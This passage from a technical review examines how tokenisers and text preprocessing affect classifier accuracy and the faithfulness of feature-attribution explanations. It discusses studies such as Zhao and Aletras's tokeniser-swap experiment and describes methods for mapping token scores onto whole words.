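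A third algorithm, unigram, instead starts with a large vocabulary and removes the entries that contribute least to the likelihood of the text. The SentencePiece program runs either BPE or unigram on raw text and treats spaces as ordinary characters, which suits languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words.

Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, show how differently real tokenisers split the geological term "anticlinal":

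| Model | Tokeniser | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece | anti, clin, al |
| RoBERTa | BPE on bytes | antic, l, inal |
| Llama-2 | BPE run by SentencePiece | ant, ic, l, inal |

Only BERT's tokeniser keeps the prefix "anti" as a unit here. The three tokenisers differ in training text and vocabulary size as well as in algorithm, so the algorithm alone may not explain this result.

### Whole words and unknown words

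Older convolutional and recurrent classifiers usually used a vocabulary of whole words. Each frequent word in the training data had its own vector, and a single unknown-word token replaced all other words.

*Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) measures how much this approach reduces performance in Turkish, where suffixes give each stem many forms. An LSTM sentiment classifier was 69% accurate when its vocabulary covered half of the running words in the training text, and about 85% accurate once coverage reached 75% to 80%. Adding rarer words did not help, apparently because common words such as "berbat" ("awful") carry most of the sentiment. The loss was larger on other tasks. The correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from about 0.25 to 0.45 when morphemes (stems and suffixes) replaced whole words.

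Subword tokenisers rarely need an unknown-word token, because they can usually build a new word from fragments. Byte-level BPE never needs one, since its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes. But some subword vocabularies have gaps. For example, the T5 language model's tokeniser cannot represent curly braces, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite*.

### Fertility and splitting ratio

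Fertility is the average number of tokens per word, and the splitting ratio is the share of words that a tokeniser cuts into more than one token. Two tokenisers can have the same fertility but different splitting ratios:

| Tokens for "the ending was unconvincing" | Fertility | Splitting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| the, ending, was, un, convinc, ing | 6/4 = 1.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| the, end, ing, was, un, convincing | 6/4 = 1.5 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

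With the second tokeniser, half of the words have more than one attribution score. A study should calculate both numbers on its own texts and report them, because a tokeniser that rarely splits words in news articles may often split medical terms.

The names of these measures vary. Altıntaş and colleagues call the splitting ratio the "proportion of continued words". Altinok reports a "continuation rate", defined as the share of tokens that are not the first in their word. Since every word has one first token, this rate must equal 1 − 1/fertility. A fertility of 6.6 should therefore give 0.85, but Altinok's table has 0.98, which would be plausible for the splitting ratio. Anyone comparing these figures with another paper's should recalculate them from the tokens.

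### What cleaning does to accuracy

Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2017), in *On the Role of Text Preprocessing in Neural Network Architectures*, tested three kinds of cleaning on two classifiers: a convolutional network and the same network with an LSTM layer added. They lowercased the text, lemmatised it (replaced each word with its dictionary form, so that "asking" becomes "ask") or joined common phrases into single tokens. These are their accuracies on film reviews and medical abstracts:

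| Preprocessing | IMDb, convolutional | IMDb, with LSTM | Ohsumed, convolutional | Ohsumed, with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word tokenisation only | 87.5 | 88.9 | 35.3 | 30.8 |
| Lowercased | 84.2 | 88.3 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| Lemmatised | 86.8 | 87.7 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| Phrases joined | 87.9 | 88.9 | 34.3 | 29.0 |

On Ohsumed, the convolutional network leads by 4.5 points without cleaning, but the network with the LSTM leads by 1.5 points after lowercasing. A study that used only one of these options could report either architecture as better, depending on which it used.

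For each classifier, word tokenisation alone, without further cleaning, was close to the best option on eight of the nine datasets. The exception for the convolutional network was a set of 2,000 film reviews, where lemmatising raised accuracy from 58.7% to 64.2%. The exception for the network with the LSTM was Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar suggest that these abstracts contain many rare terms, so merging different forms of a word gives the classifier more examples of each. Preprocessing mattered least on the two largest datasets, each with more than 100,000 texts. Each accuracy is an average of only two runs, so small differences may be noise.

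A classifier that starts from pretrained word vectors also depends on how the vectors' training text was preprocessed. When Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar combined vectors trained on lowercased text with a dataset that kept its capitals, many capitalised words had no vector. The convolutional network's accuracy on newsgroup posts fell from 89.2% to 84.6%, although the network with the LSTM improved slightly.

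Pretrained transformers are sensitive to cleaning too. In *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024) applied the three cleaning techniques that earlier papers mention most often, alone and in combination, to nine classifiers and four datasets. The accuracy of XLNet, a transformer, differed by up to 25% between the best and worst choice on IMDb. After suitable cleaning, a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from individual words, sometimes beat the best transformer by 2%. These are extreme cases, and one study in their review found that cleaning made little difference to most networks built on an Indonesian version of BERT.

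The evidence on preprocessing for classifiers that count words conflicts. Siino and colleagues describe one study in which lemmatising improved results and another in which it lowered the accuracy of a support vector machine on tweets. The effect of deleting stop words, which are very common words, depends on which words are on the list. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (2025) cites earlier work on document search in which lists adapted to the context worked better than a predefined one. In sentiment analysis, deleting "not" may remove the word that decides the label.

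Truncation cuts off text beyond a maximum number of tokens, often 512 for BERT-style models. How many words fit within that limit depends on fertility, the average number of tokens per word. At the extremes in Altinok's study, 512 tokens would cover about 449 words at a fertility of 1.14 and about 78 at 6.6. Altinok reports that Kaya and Tantuğ (2024) found that adding morphological tags to Turkish text made sequences longer and generally lowered performance under a 512-token limit. The tags may also have lowered performance in other ways, but a researcher should record how much text each classifier loses to truncation before comparing accuracy.

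### What the tokeniser does to accuracy

Comparing BERT with RoBERTa cannot isolate the effect of their tokenisers, because the models also differ in training data and other respects. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 language models with the same architecture, training data and initial weights, each with a different existing tokeniser.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated these 14 models on a wide range of benchmarks in five languages. Depending on the language, the best model's average score was 3.4 to 8.0 points above the worst's. The tokeniser must be responsible for these gaps, but not necessarily through the way it splits words. A larger vocabulary needs more token vectors, so the models ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. As with tuning budgets, equalising one quantity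 also left another unequal. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, about 100 billion, but that is roughly 100 gigabytes of text for a tokeniser that reads single bytes and 471 gigabytes for Gemma-2's.

Lopardo and colleagues then tested whether any of 29 tokeniser measures, including fertility, predicted performance, using 159 models in nine languages. Many measures had a statistically significant correlation with performance, but the strongest overall was only 0.27, and most correlated positively on some tasks and negatively on others. Matching two classifiers on fertility therefore does not ensure that tokenisation affects their accuracy equally. The study used pretrained language models answering benchmark questions, so the effect on fine-tuned classifiers may differ in size.

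Altinok's results come closer to ordinary text classification. Altinok pretrained BERT-style models with WordPiece vocabularies of different sizes and fine-tuned each one. These results are for tokenisers trained on about 80 gigabytes of text:

| Vocabulary size | Fertility | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Accuracy on whether one sentence follows from another (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.6 | 82.8 | 76 |
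| 10,000 | 3.9 | 84.1 | 80 |
| 32,000 | 1.7 | 84.7 | 82 |
| 52,000 | 1.4 | 85.7 | 83 |
| 128,000 | 1.18 | 85.5 | 82 |

Sentiment accuracy varied by less than three points, while the number of tokens per word varied more than fivefold. Two of these models could count as equally accurate and still produce explanations of very different lengths. Altinok sometimes links the best sentiment results to vocabularies of 20,000 to 32,000 tokens, but the highest accuracies are at 52,000 or more. The accuracy tables don't report variation between seeds, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

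Altinok also argues that splits at the boundaries between stems and suffixes help with grammatical tasks. Unigram tends to respect such boundaries better than BPE, as Bostrom and Durrett found in 2020. Truong and colleagues tested whether this matters for negation, using about 2,100 English words with a negating prefix or suffix, such as "unintended" and "effortless", and a similar number without one. They fine-tuned five models to tell the two groups apart:

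| Model | Negating affixes kept as one token (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.6 | 94.9 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-2 | 61.4 | 93.8 |
| XLNet | 70.7 | 93.2 |
| ALBERT | 73.7 | 94.5 |

BERT preserved the fewest affixes and was the most accurate. The test set had only about 830 words, so the differences in accuracy may be due to chance, but clean splits were clearly not necessary for success. They were not necessary for sentiment classification either, as prompted models classified sentences containing these words about as accurately as other sentences, or more accurately.

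How words are split into tokens may matter more to a prompted model that has had no training on the task. Truong and colleagues added hyphens so that the affix would become a separate token, turning "unintended" into "un-intended". With the same two examples in the prompt, Llama-2's accuracy on negated words rose from 77% to 96%, and GPT-4's from 89% to 92%. The hyphen also draws attention to the affix, so the change in tokenisation may not explain all of the improvement.

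### What an explanation can no longer show

If a script deletes "the", "was" and "not" from "the ending was not convincing", the classifier receives "ending convincing". No attribution method can then highlight "not" to explain a negative prediction, even if annotators chose that word as the main evidence.

Cleaning the text also distorts scores that measure how well explanations agree with human annotators. If annotators marked "not" and "convincing", an explanation of the cleaned text can include at most one of those two words. But a method that picks one word at random has a 50% chance of choosing a marked word from the cleaned text, compared with 40% from the original five words. A study should therefore calculate the score of random explanations separately for each cleaning procedure.

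Cleaning can also replace the writer's words with different ones. In examples from Siino and colleagues, one technique turns "I am not happy today!" into "I am sad today!", and another replaces every hashtag with the word "HASHTAG". An explanation might then highlight "sad", or show that a hashtag mattered without showing which one.

Truncation removes whole passages from the explanation. Suppose a 500-word review gives its verdict in the last paragraph, starting at word 350. With a limit of 512 tokens, a classifier whose tokeniser has a fertility of 1.2 tokens per word would read the first 427 words, including part of the verdict, while one with a fertility of 1.6 would read only the first 320 and miss the verdict entirely. An explanation that highlights nothing in the last paragraph would be correct about the second classifier, but a reader might take it as a failure of the explanation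 method.

An unknown-word token is more misleading, because software can display the original word instead of the token. Highlighting that word would suggest that the classifier used its meaning, when any other unknown word in that position would have produced the same result. The display should mark which words were unknown to the classifier.

One of Altinok's example sentences contains the ungrammatical Turkish word "kullanmabilen". The whole-word LSTM represented this word with an unknown-word token, which the heatmap mildly emphasised. For the transformer, which used a WordPiece vocabulary of 32,000, LIME concentrated its scores on the word's two fragments, "kullanma" and "bilen". The transformer's predictions had zero correlation with the correct answers on this task, so the second explanation, though it looks much better, does not mean that the model could recognise ungrammatical sentences.

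Subword splits also limit how precise an explanation can be. BERT kept the negating affix as one token in only about half of the words Truong and colleagues tested. For the rest, a token-level explanation cannot give the affix a separate score, although the fine-tuned model usually recognised the negation. The way a tokeniser splits words may also change faithfulness scores, but this needs a separate test.

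### Identical preprocessing or the best for each classifier

A researcher can give every classifier the same preprocessing or choose the best preprocessing for each one.

| Policy | Question it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical for all | Does the architecture make a difference when the input is the same? | The shared choice may suit one architecture better |
| Best for each | Which complete system should an organisation use? | Architecture and preprocessing change together |

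Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar recommend consistent preprocessing when comparing systems, but in their own results on Ohsumed, which classifier performed better depended on the preprocessing applied to both. A researcher who gives every classifier the same input should therefore test at least two shared procedures, such as the original text and lowercased text. If the ranking changes, each conclusion applies only to the procedure that produced it.

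Preprocessing is also difficult to make identical because some tokenisers clean the text themselves. When Altıntaş and colleagues rewrote questions in decorative Unicode characters, accuracy fell by 53% on average, but by only 11% for the model with XGLM's tokeniser, which converts such characters to ordinary letters. An "uncased" BERT lowercases its input even if the researcher's script does not. Researchers should compare the final tokens each classifier receives as well as the output of the cleaning script.

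Replacing a pretrained transformer's tokeniser usually means pretraining the model again, so it is easier to train the convolutional network or LSTM on the transformer's tokens. All the classifiers then receive the same tokens, but the convolutional network or LSTM can no longer use pretrained vectors for whole words, which may make it less accurate.

Under the best-for-each policy, preprocessing is another hyperparameter and belongs in the tuning budget. Three yes-or-no choices (lowercasing, lemmatising and deleting stop words) give eight possible procedures, so trying 25 configurations with each would take 200 trials.

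The preprocessing that gives the highest accuracy may not be the best choice for a study of explanations. If deleting stop words, including "not", raises validation accuracy by 0.2 points, the gain may be noise, and explanations can no longer show whether "not" affected the prediction. It makes sense to decide in advance how much accuracy loss is acceptable and use the lightest cleaning that stays within that limit.

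## Testing whether the tokeniser explains a difference in faithfulness

Even with fair tuning and preprocessing, one classifier's explanations may score as more faithful only because its tokeniser splits words differently. Zhao and Aletras (2024) tested this most directly in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, which compares monolingual models with multilingual ones, whose tokenisers use a single vocabulary for about 100 languages. A multilingual tokeniser has fewer entries for each language, so it usually splits more words.

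Zhao and Aletras studied English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, using three tasks in each language, such as sentiment analysis or paraphrase identification. For each language, they compared a monolingual BERT with multilingual BERT (mBERT), and a monolingual RoBERTa with its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R. They fine-tuned these 12 models and explained the predictions with five methods: attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

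### Faithfulness relative to random explanations

One model's output may fall much further than another's when text disappears, whatever the quality of the explanations. Zhao and Aletras therefore normalise their scores. Let *R* be the rationale, meaning the highest-scored tokens. Let *p*(*X*) be the probability of the predicted label for the full text, *p*(*R*) the probability when only the rationale remains, *p*(*X*∖*R*) the probability without the rationale, and *p*(0) the probability when every embedding is zero. Then

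$$
\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{p(X)-p(X\setminus R)}{p(X)-p(0)},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{p(R)-p(0)}{p(X)-p(0)}.
$$

The published formulas also replace any negative fall in probability with zero. Higher is better for both scores.

In the invented review from the first section, the word-level classifier gave the label a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.50 without "unconvincing" and 0.80 with only that word. If it gives 0.40 for a zeroed input, comprehensiveness is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.80, and sufficiency is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.80.

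Zhao and Aletras average each score over rationales containing 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, or 1%, 5% and 10% for tasks with long texts. They then divide this average by the score for random attributions. If random attributions had a comprehensiveness of 0.40 in the example, the final score would be 2.0. A score of 1 means the method did no better than chance.

This ratio can fall because the attributions got worse or because random removal did more damage, and splitting words into more tokens could increase that damage. Suppose a researcher removes 20% of the tokens from a ten-word text at random. With one token per word, two words disappear. With two tokens per word, removing four of the 20 tokens damages 3.7 words on average. The random score would probably rise and the ratio fall, even if the attribution method still picked the right words.

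### Similar accuracy, different faithfulness

Each monolingual model's accuracy, averaged over the three tasks in its language, was within 3.1 percentage points of its multilingual counterpart's. The gap could be wider on individual tasks, such as Hindi inference, where XLM-R was 72.4% accurate and Hindi RoBERTa 63.1%.

The differences in faithfulness were larger, and they went in opposite directions for the two model families. These are the gaps in comprehensiveness, with positive numbers meaning that the multilingual model scored higher:

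| Language | mBERT minus BERT | XLM-R minus RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.079 | −0.378 |
| Chinese | 0.129 | −0.157 |
| Spanish | 0.168 | −0.121 |
| French | 0.202 | −0.455 |
| Hindi | −0.080 | −0.018 |

The largest gap was in French, where RoBERTa scored 1.510 and XLM-R scored 1.055, barely better than random. Most of this gap came from product reviews, where RoBERTa averaged 2.07 over the five methods and XLM-R averaged 1.03. On paraphrase identification, they averaged 1.18 and 1.11.

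### The correlation with fertility

XLM-R's tokeniser split 26.1% of the English words, while RoBERTa's split only 7.6%. To see whether such differences could explain the results, Zhao and Aletras calculated the gap in fertility (tokens per word) for each pair of models in English, Spanish and French:

| Pair | Fertility gap | Comprehensiveness gap |
|---|---|---|
| English, BERT family | 0.064 | 0.079 |
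| Spanish, BERT family | 0.086 | 0.168 |
| French, BERT family | 0.005 | 0.202 |
| English, RoBERTa family | 0.195 | −0.250 |
| Spanish, RoBERTa family | 0.119 | −0.099 |
| French, RoBERTa family | 0.186 | −0.434 |

The two gaps have a correlation of −0.91. The more finely the multilingual tokeniser split words relative to the monolingual one, the worse the multilingual model scored.

The paper's version of this table seems to have the BERT and RoBERTa labels swapped, so the labels above follow the paper's text and the fertilities in its appendix. The comprehensiveness gaps for the RoBERTa family also match the results for XLM-R large, which has 550 million parameters, rather than the 278-million-parameter base model used in the main experiments. With the base model's gaps, the correlation would be −0.94, so this mix-up does not weaken the result. One sentence in the paper also associates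 a fertility gap above 0.1 with higher faithfulness for the multilingual model, but the table shows lower faithfulness. The labels and this sentence are worth checking in the published version before citing these results.

A correlation based on six pairs is very uncertain. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.99 to −0.38, but the same multilingual models appear in three languages, so the pairs are not independent. They also form two clusters, one for each model family. A variable that is 0 for the BERT family and 1 for the RoBERTa family has a correlation of −0.89 with the comprehensiveness gap. Almost anything that distinguishes the families, such as their pretraining data, would therefore correlate with the gap nearly as strongly as fertility does.

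The appendix reports each task separately, which gives 18 pairs instead of six. With the base model, and with scores averaged over the five attribution methods, the correlation across these pairs is only −0.29. It is 0.36 within the BERT family and −0.08 within the RoBERTa family. On Spanish product reviews, for example, mBERT produced 0.166 more tokens per word than Spanish BERT, but its comprehensiveness was much higher (1.64 against 1.13). These single-task results are noisy, but they show little sign that fertility matters within a model family.

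The Hindi results also count against the tokeniser explanation. Hindi RoBERTa's tokeniser produced 3.67 tokens per word and XLM-R's only 1.52. If finer splitting lowered the scores, XLM-R should have had a clear advantage in Hindi, but its comprehensiveness was almost the same as Hindi RoBERTa's. Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out of the correlation because they saw no substantial difference in faithfulness there, but the lack of a difference is evidence against the explanation. Adding the two Hindi pairs changes the correlation from −0.91 to −0.14, although a single extreme pair largely determines that figure. Leaving out Chinese is easier to justify because it has no spaces to mark where words end.

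### Model size as a rival explanation

Zhao and Aletras also suggest that larger models are harder to explain. XLM-R has 2.2 times as many parameters as the English RoBERTa, while mBERT has only 1.5 times as many as the English BERT. Size could therefore account for the difference between the two families.

But the base models differ in size almost entirely because their tokenisers have different vocabularies. The layers that process the text are no bigger in XLM-R than in English RoBERTa, but XLM-R has about 200,000 more vocabulary entries. Each entry needs an embedding of 768 numbers, which adds about 154 million parameters, almost exactly the difference in size between the two models.

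A better test of model size uses the same tokeniser for both models. XLM-R base and XLM-R large share a tokeniser and a pretraining corpus, but the large version has twice as many layers. When Zhao and Aletras replaced the base version with the large one, the average sufficiency gap with monolingual RoBERTa widened from −0.100 to −0.186. The comprehensiveness gap narrowed slightly, from −0.226 to −0.197.

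They also compared two sizes of English BERT. Averaged over the three tasks, BERT-base scored 1.525 for comprehensiveness and 1.145 for sufficiency, while BERT-large scored 1.413 and 1.054. Increasing model size may therefore lower faithfulness scores even if the tokeniser stays the same. However, neither size nor fertility explains why mBERT had higher scores than BERT in most languages, since mBERT is larger and usually splits more words.

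Unequal tuning could also contribute to these differences. Zhao and Aletras used hyperparameters from earlier papers where they could. Otherwise, they used the same default settings for every model, including a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. Settings that suit a model with 125 million parameters may not suit one with 550 million.

The effect of model size on faithfulness depends on the type of explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations in which a language model edits a text so that its own prediction should change. Faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size. These explanations are not feature attributions, so the result does not contradict the one for BERT.

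### Swapping the tokeniser

Zhao and Aletras gave English RoBERTa and XLM-R a French tokeniser to separate the tokeniser's effect from that of the rest of the model. They chose French because the gap in faithfulness was largest in that language.

A model with a new tokeniser needs an embedding for every new token. Random embeddings would discard much of what the model had learned, so researchers build the new embeddings from those of related tokens. For English RoBERTa, Zhao and Aletras used the method that Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz (2021), in *WECHSEL*, developed to transfer a model to a new language:

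1. Copy all the weights of the English model except its token embeddings.
2. Replace the English tokeniser with a French one.
3. Represent the French and English tokens in a shared space, using word vectors that a bilingual dictionary has aligned.
4. For each French token, find the ten most similar English tokens and take a weighted average of their embeddings from the original model.

The weight of an English token with similarity *s* is proportional to exp(*s*/0.1). If a French token had only two English neighbours, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights would be 73% and 27%, so the new embedding would lie much closer to that of the more similar token.

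For XLM-R, they used *FOCUS* (2023), a related method that needs no bilingual dictionary. Many French tokens are already in XLM-R's vocabulary, and these keep their embeddings. For each remaining token, FOCUS takes a weighted average of the embeddings of similar tokens that the two vocabularies share.

These are the comprehensiveness scores on the French tasks:

| Model | Attention | Integrated gradients | Mean of all five methods |
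|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.573 | 1.667 | 1.510 |
| English RoBERTa, French tokeniser | 1.305 | 1.474 | 1.345 |
| XLM-R, French tokeniser | 1.394 | 1.435 | 1.370 |
| XLM-R, original tokeniser | 1.087 | 1.069 | 1.055 |

With the French tokeniser, XLM-R's score for attention rose from 1.087 to 1.394, which closed 63% of its gap with French RoBERTa. On average over the five methods, the swap closed 69% of the gap. The results for sufficiency were similar, except that DeepLift hardly improved.

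Zhao and Aletras conclude that the gap comes mainly from differences in tokenisation rather than in how the models process meaning. The swap is much better evidence for this than the correlation, because it compares the same XLM-R before and after the change. However, the swap changed more than how the model split words.

### What else the swap changed

The adapted English RoBERTa had learned a great deal of French before Zhao and Aletras used it. Minixhofer and colleagues, who published the model, had replaced its embeddings and trained it for another 250,000 steps on French text. If its scores are similar to French RoBERTa's, that training could be the reason. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained their own French tokeniser for the model, so it may not split words exactly as French RoBERTa does, even though Zhao and Aletras describe the two models as sharing a tokeniser.

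XLM-R is the more useful case, but the swap also gave it new embeddings for many French tokens and a vocabulary devoted to French, either of which could have affected the scores. A control could test the effect of the new embeddings by keeping XLM-R's original tokeniser and rebuilding the same share of its French embeddings by averaging. If comprehensiveness rose in that model too, finer splitting would not be the cause of the improvement.

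The reverse swap, giving French RoBERTa XLM-R's tokeniser, would be another useful control. If finer splitting lowers comprehensiveness, French RoBERTa should score lower after the swap. A decline would be hard to attribute to a vocabulary better suited to French, though poor new embeddings could also cause it.

The study also cannot show how much of the improvement was due to chance. Zhao and Aletras trained each model with three seeds but explained only the best of the three. Because explanations vary with the seed, a comparison of four French models needs several seeds per model.

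Even if tokenisation alone caused the improvement, the explanations might not have become more faithful. The rationales contained a fixed share of the tokens, so their length in words depended on the tokeniser. For example, Spanish BERT keeps "defectos" ("defects") as one token, while mBERT splits it into "def", "ecto" and "s". In a text of 30 tokens, a 10% rationale has three tokens, which could be three whole words for Spanish BERT but only "defectos" for mBERT. Removing one word would probably change the output less than removing three, even if both models relied on the same words.

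Zhao and Aletras found that the difference in sufficiency between mBERT and monolingual BERT depended on the length of the rationale. mBERT's sufficiency was on average 0.106 higher with a 10% rationale, but only 0.030 higher with a 50% rationale. In English, the difference reversed, from 0.128 in favour of mBERT to 0.042 in favour of BERT. The models' short rationales could differ because their tokens have different lengths or because the models rank tokens differently.

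The tokeniser may also change which tokens the attribution methods favour. In the examples Zhao and Aletras examined, rationales from multilingual models contained more pronouns, prepositions and articles, while those from monolingual models contained more nouns and adjectives. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that some attribution methods systematically favour certain positions or tokens, such as commas and full stops, in classifiers based on BERT and the newer ModernBERT. Changing the tokeniser changes the tokens and their positions, which could change a method's faithfulness without changing how the model processes the text.

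### Soft metrics show almost no gap

The results look very different under two measures that do not require a fixed rationale length. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, introduced "soft" comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove part of every token instead of removing some tokens entirely. Both measures randomly set numbers in each token's embedding to zero, with a probability that depends on the token's attribution score. If a token has a score of 0.7, soft comprehensiveness sets each number to zero with 70% probability, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with 70% probability.

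These are the average gaps in comprehensiveness between the multilingual and monolingual models:

| Comparison | Ordinary comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT minus BERT | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| XLM-R minus RoBERTa | −0.226 | −0.011 |

The improvement from the tokeniser swap also disappears. For attention on the French tasks, soft comprehensiveness was between 1.097 and 1.100 for all four models.

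The gap on the ordinary metrics may have come mainly from token-based rationale lengths. Zhao and Aletras suggest this, since the soft metrics use every token's score and may be less sensitive to how the tokeniser splits the text. Alternatively, the soft metrics may be unable to detect real differences.

The 2023 paper measured this ability using diagnosticity, the share of comparisons in which a metric scores an attribution method higher than random attributions for the same text. If ties were rare, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would score about 0.5. Soft comprehensiveness scored 0.529 and soft sufficiency 0.462. The ordinary versions scored lower, at 0.394 and 0.349 respectively, perhaps partly because they produce more ties. The soft metrics are therefore better by this test, but still close to chance.

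The 2024 results also suggest that soft comprehensiveness is insensitive. For English, it stayed between 1.17 and 1.22 across all models, tasks and attribution methods, while ordinary comprehensiveness ranged from 0.92 to 3.21. A measure that barely separates attention from DeepLift on any model is unlikely to show a difference between tokenisers. The lack of a gap in soft comprehensiveness is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally well explained. There is also reason to be cautious about the original gap, because the ordinary metrics have low diagnosticity.

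Metrics often disagree because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. A study of tokenisers should report more than one measure, and first check that each can distinguish good attributions from random ones on the models it uses.

### A cleaner experiment

The ideal experiment would compare models that differ only in the tokeniser. Pretraining such models takes a lot of compute, but the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues trained for *TokSuite* come close. A researcher could fine-tune each on the same classification tasks, with equal tuning effort and several seeds, and compare the faithfulness of their explanations.

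Altinok's Turkish models would allow a similar test with encoders, because their fertility varies far more than their sentiment accuracy. If fertility matters as much as the correlation of −0.91 suggests, faithfulness should fall steadily as the vocabulary gets smaller.

These models would also extend the evidence beyond the models Zhao and Aletras tested. No one seems to have repeated the tokeniser swap with decoder models yet. Zhao and Aletras note that decoder models such as Llama and Mistral are multilingual by default, which makes monolingual counterparts hard to find. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) evaluates explanations of decoder models using both soft metrics and whole-token removal, but compares attribution methods rather than tokenisers.

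In byte-level models, the number of tokens in a word depends only on its spelling, so multilingual and monolingual models split the word the same way. If they still differed in faithfulness, word splitting could not explain the difference.

An experiment that needs less compute is to fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model. The first would use the normal splits, and the second would receive some words in smaller pieces from the existing vocabulary. For example, the single token "defects" could become "def" and "ects", if both are in the vocabulary. Both copies would have the same architecture, size, pretraining and embeddings. The second might be less accurate because such splits were rare in pretraining, so the researcher should start with mild changes and report both accuracies.

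The faithfulness test should also remove the same amount of text from each model's input. One option is to remove a fixed number of the highest-scored words for each dataset, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) does in one of its measures. The study should report the attribution score and the random score separately, as well as their ratio, so that readers can see which score changed.

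Models may also react differently to missing text because they have not learned to handle it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a removal test is valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Randomly masking whole words while fine-tuning every model would partly meet this condition. If the gap between tokenisers then disappeared, it probably came from how the models handle damaged text rather than from how faithfully the methods explain them.

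## Putting attributions on common units

Splitting words into fragments can lower comprehensiveness, as the film-review example in the first section showed. Common units solve this problem. Suppose a linear model rates the text "Bland and unpalatable food". "Bland" adds 0.4 to the output for the negative class, "unpalatable" adds 0.6, and the other two words add nothing. If the model reads whole words and the attributions are exactly right, removing the words in order of importance lowers the output by a running total of 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Comprehensiveness is the mean of these four drops, 3.6 / 4 = 0.90.

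Now suppose the tokeniser splits "unpalatable" into "un", "palat" and "able", and each fragment adds 0.2. The attributions are still perfect, but "bland" is now the highest-scored token. Removing one token at a time lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness drops to 4.8 / 6 = 0.80. To avoid this, a researcher can score and remove the same units, usually words, for every classifier.

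*Inseq* (2023), which introduced a toolkit for explaining text generation, calls merging scores "a fundamental but often overlooked step". Software can also hide the need to merge them. *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques* (2021) reproduces one tool's output, in which a column headed "Word Importance" lists "pan", "de" and "mic" as separate items. Interpreto scores whole words by default because fragments can be hard to interpret, as Poché and colleagues note.

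### Matching tokens to words

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the original text into words with one program, and record the position of each word's first and last characters (its span).
2. Run each classifier's tokeniser on the text, and record the span of every token in the original text.
3. Assign each token to the word whose span contains it.
4. Merge the scores of each word's tokens into one score.
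5. In the faithfulness test, rank the words by these scores and remove all of a word's tokens together.

*Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) uses character spans to compare BERT with models that use tokens from spaCy, a language-processing library. In its example, "It's a good day.", one tokeniser keeps "good" whole and the other splits it into "go" and "od". If we number the characters from zero and skip the spaces, "good" covers characters 5 to 8, "go" covers 5 and 6, and "od" covers 7 and 8, so both fragments belong to "good". Skipping spaces helps because some tokenisers attach the space to the word that follows it.

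A token sometimes crosses a word boundary, and Lai and colleagues then divide its score in proportion to its characters. If a token covers characters *s* to *t* and a word covers *i* to *j*, the word's share of the score is

$$
\frac{\min(j,t)-\max(i,s)+1}{t-s+1}.
$$

For a token covering characters 4 to 6 and a word covering 2 to 5, the share is 2/3. Lai and colleagues' printed formula gives the same answer here but gives too much to a word strictly inside a longer token. When a three-character token covers three one-character words, their formula assigns shares of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which total 4/3 of the token's score. The formula above assigns 1/3 to each word.

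Dividing a score this way assumes that every character in the token matters equally. If few tokens cross word boundaries, joining the affected words into one unit for all the classifiers is safer.

Words that cleaning or truncation removes from a classifier's input should stay in the list with a score of zero. If a script deletes "and" from the example, comprehensiveness over the remaining three words is (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.87. Over all four words it is 0.90, the same as for a classifier that receives the full text.

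Step 5 also needs care if the researcher replaces removed words with mask tokens. "Unpalatable" would leave three masks in one classifier's input and one in another's, and the number of masks carries some information about the missing word. Using one mask per word removes this difference.

### Special tokens, punctuation and text without spaces

Transformers add special tokens to the text, such as a start marker whose final representation many BERT classifiers use to choose the label. An attribution method may give this marker a high score, although it corresponds to no word. The researcher should exclude special tokens from the ranking, always leave them in the input, and report how much of the total score they received. With integrated gradients, it helps to use the same special tokens in the baseline, because they then score zero and the words account for the whole change in output. In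 a prompted classifier, the instruction around the text can stay fixed in the same way.

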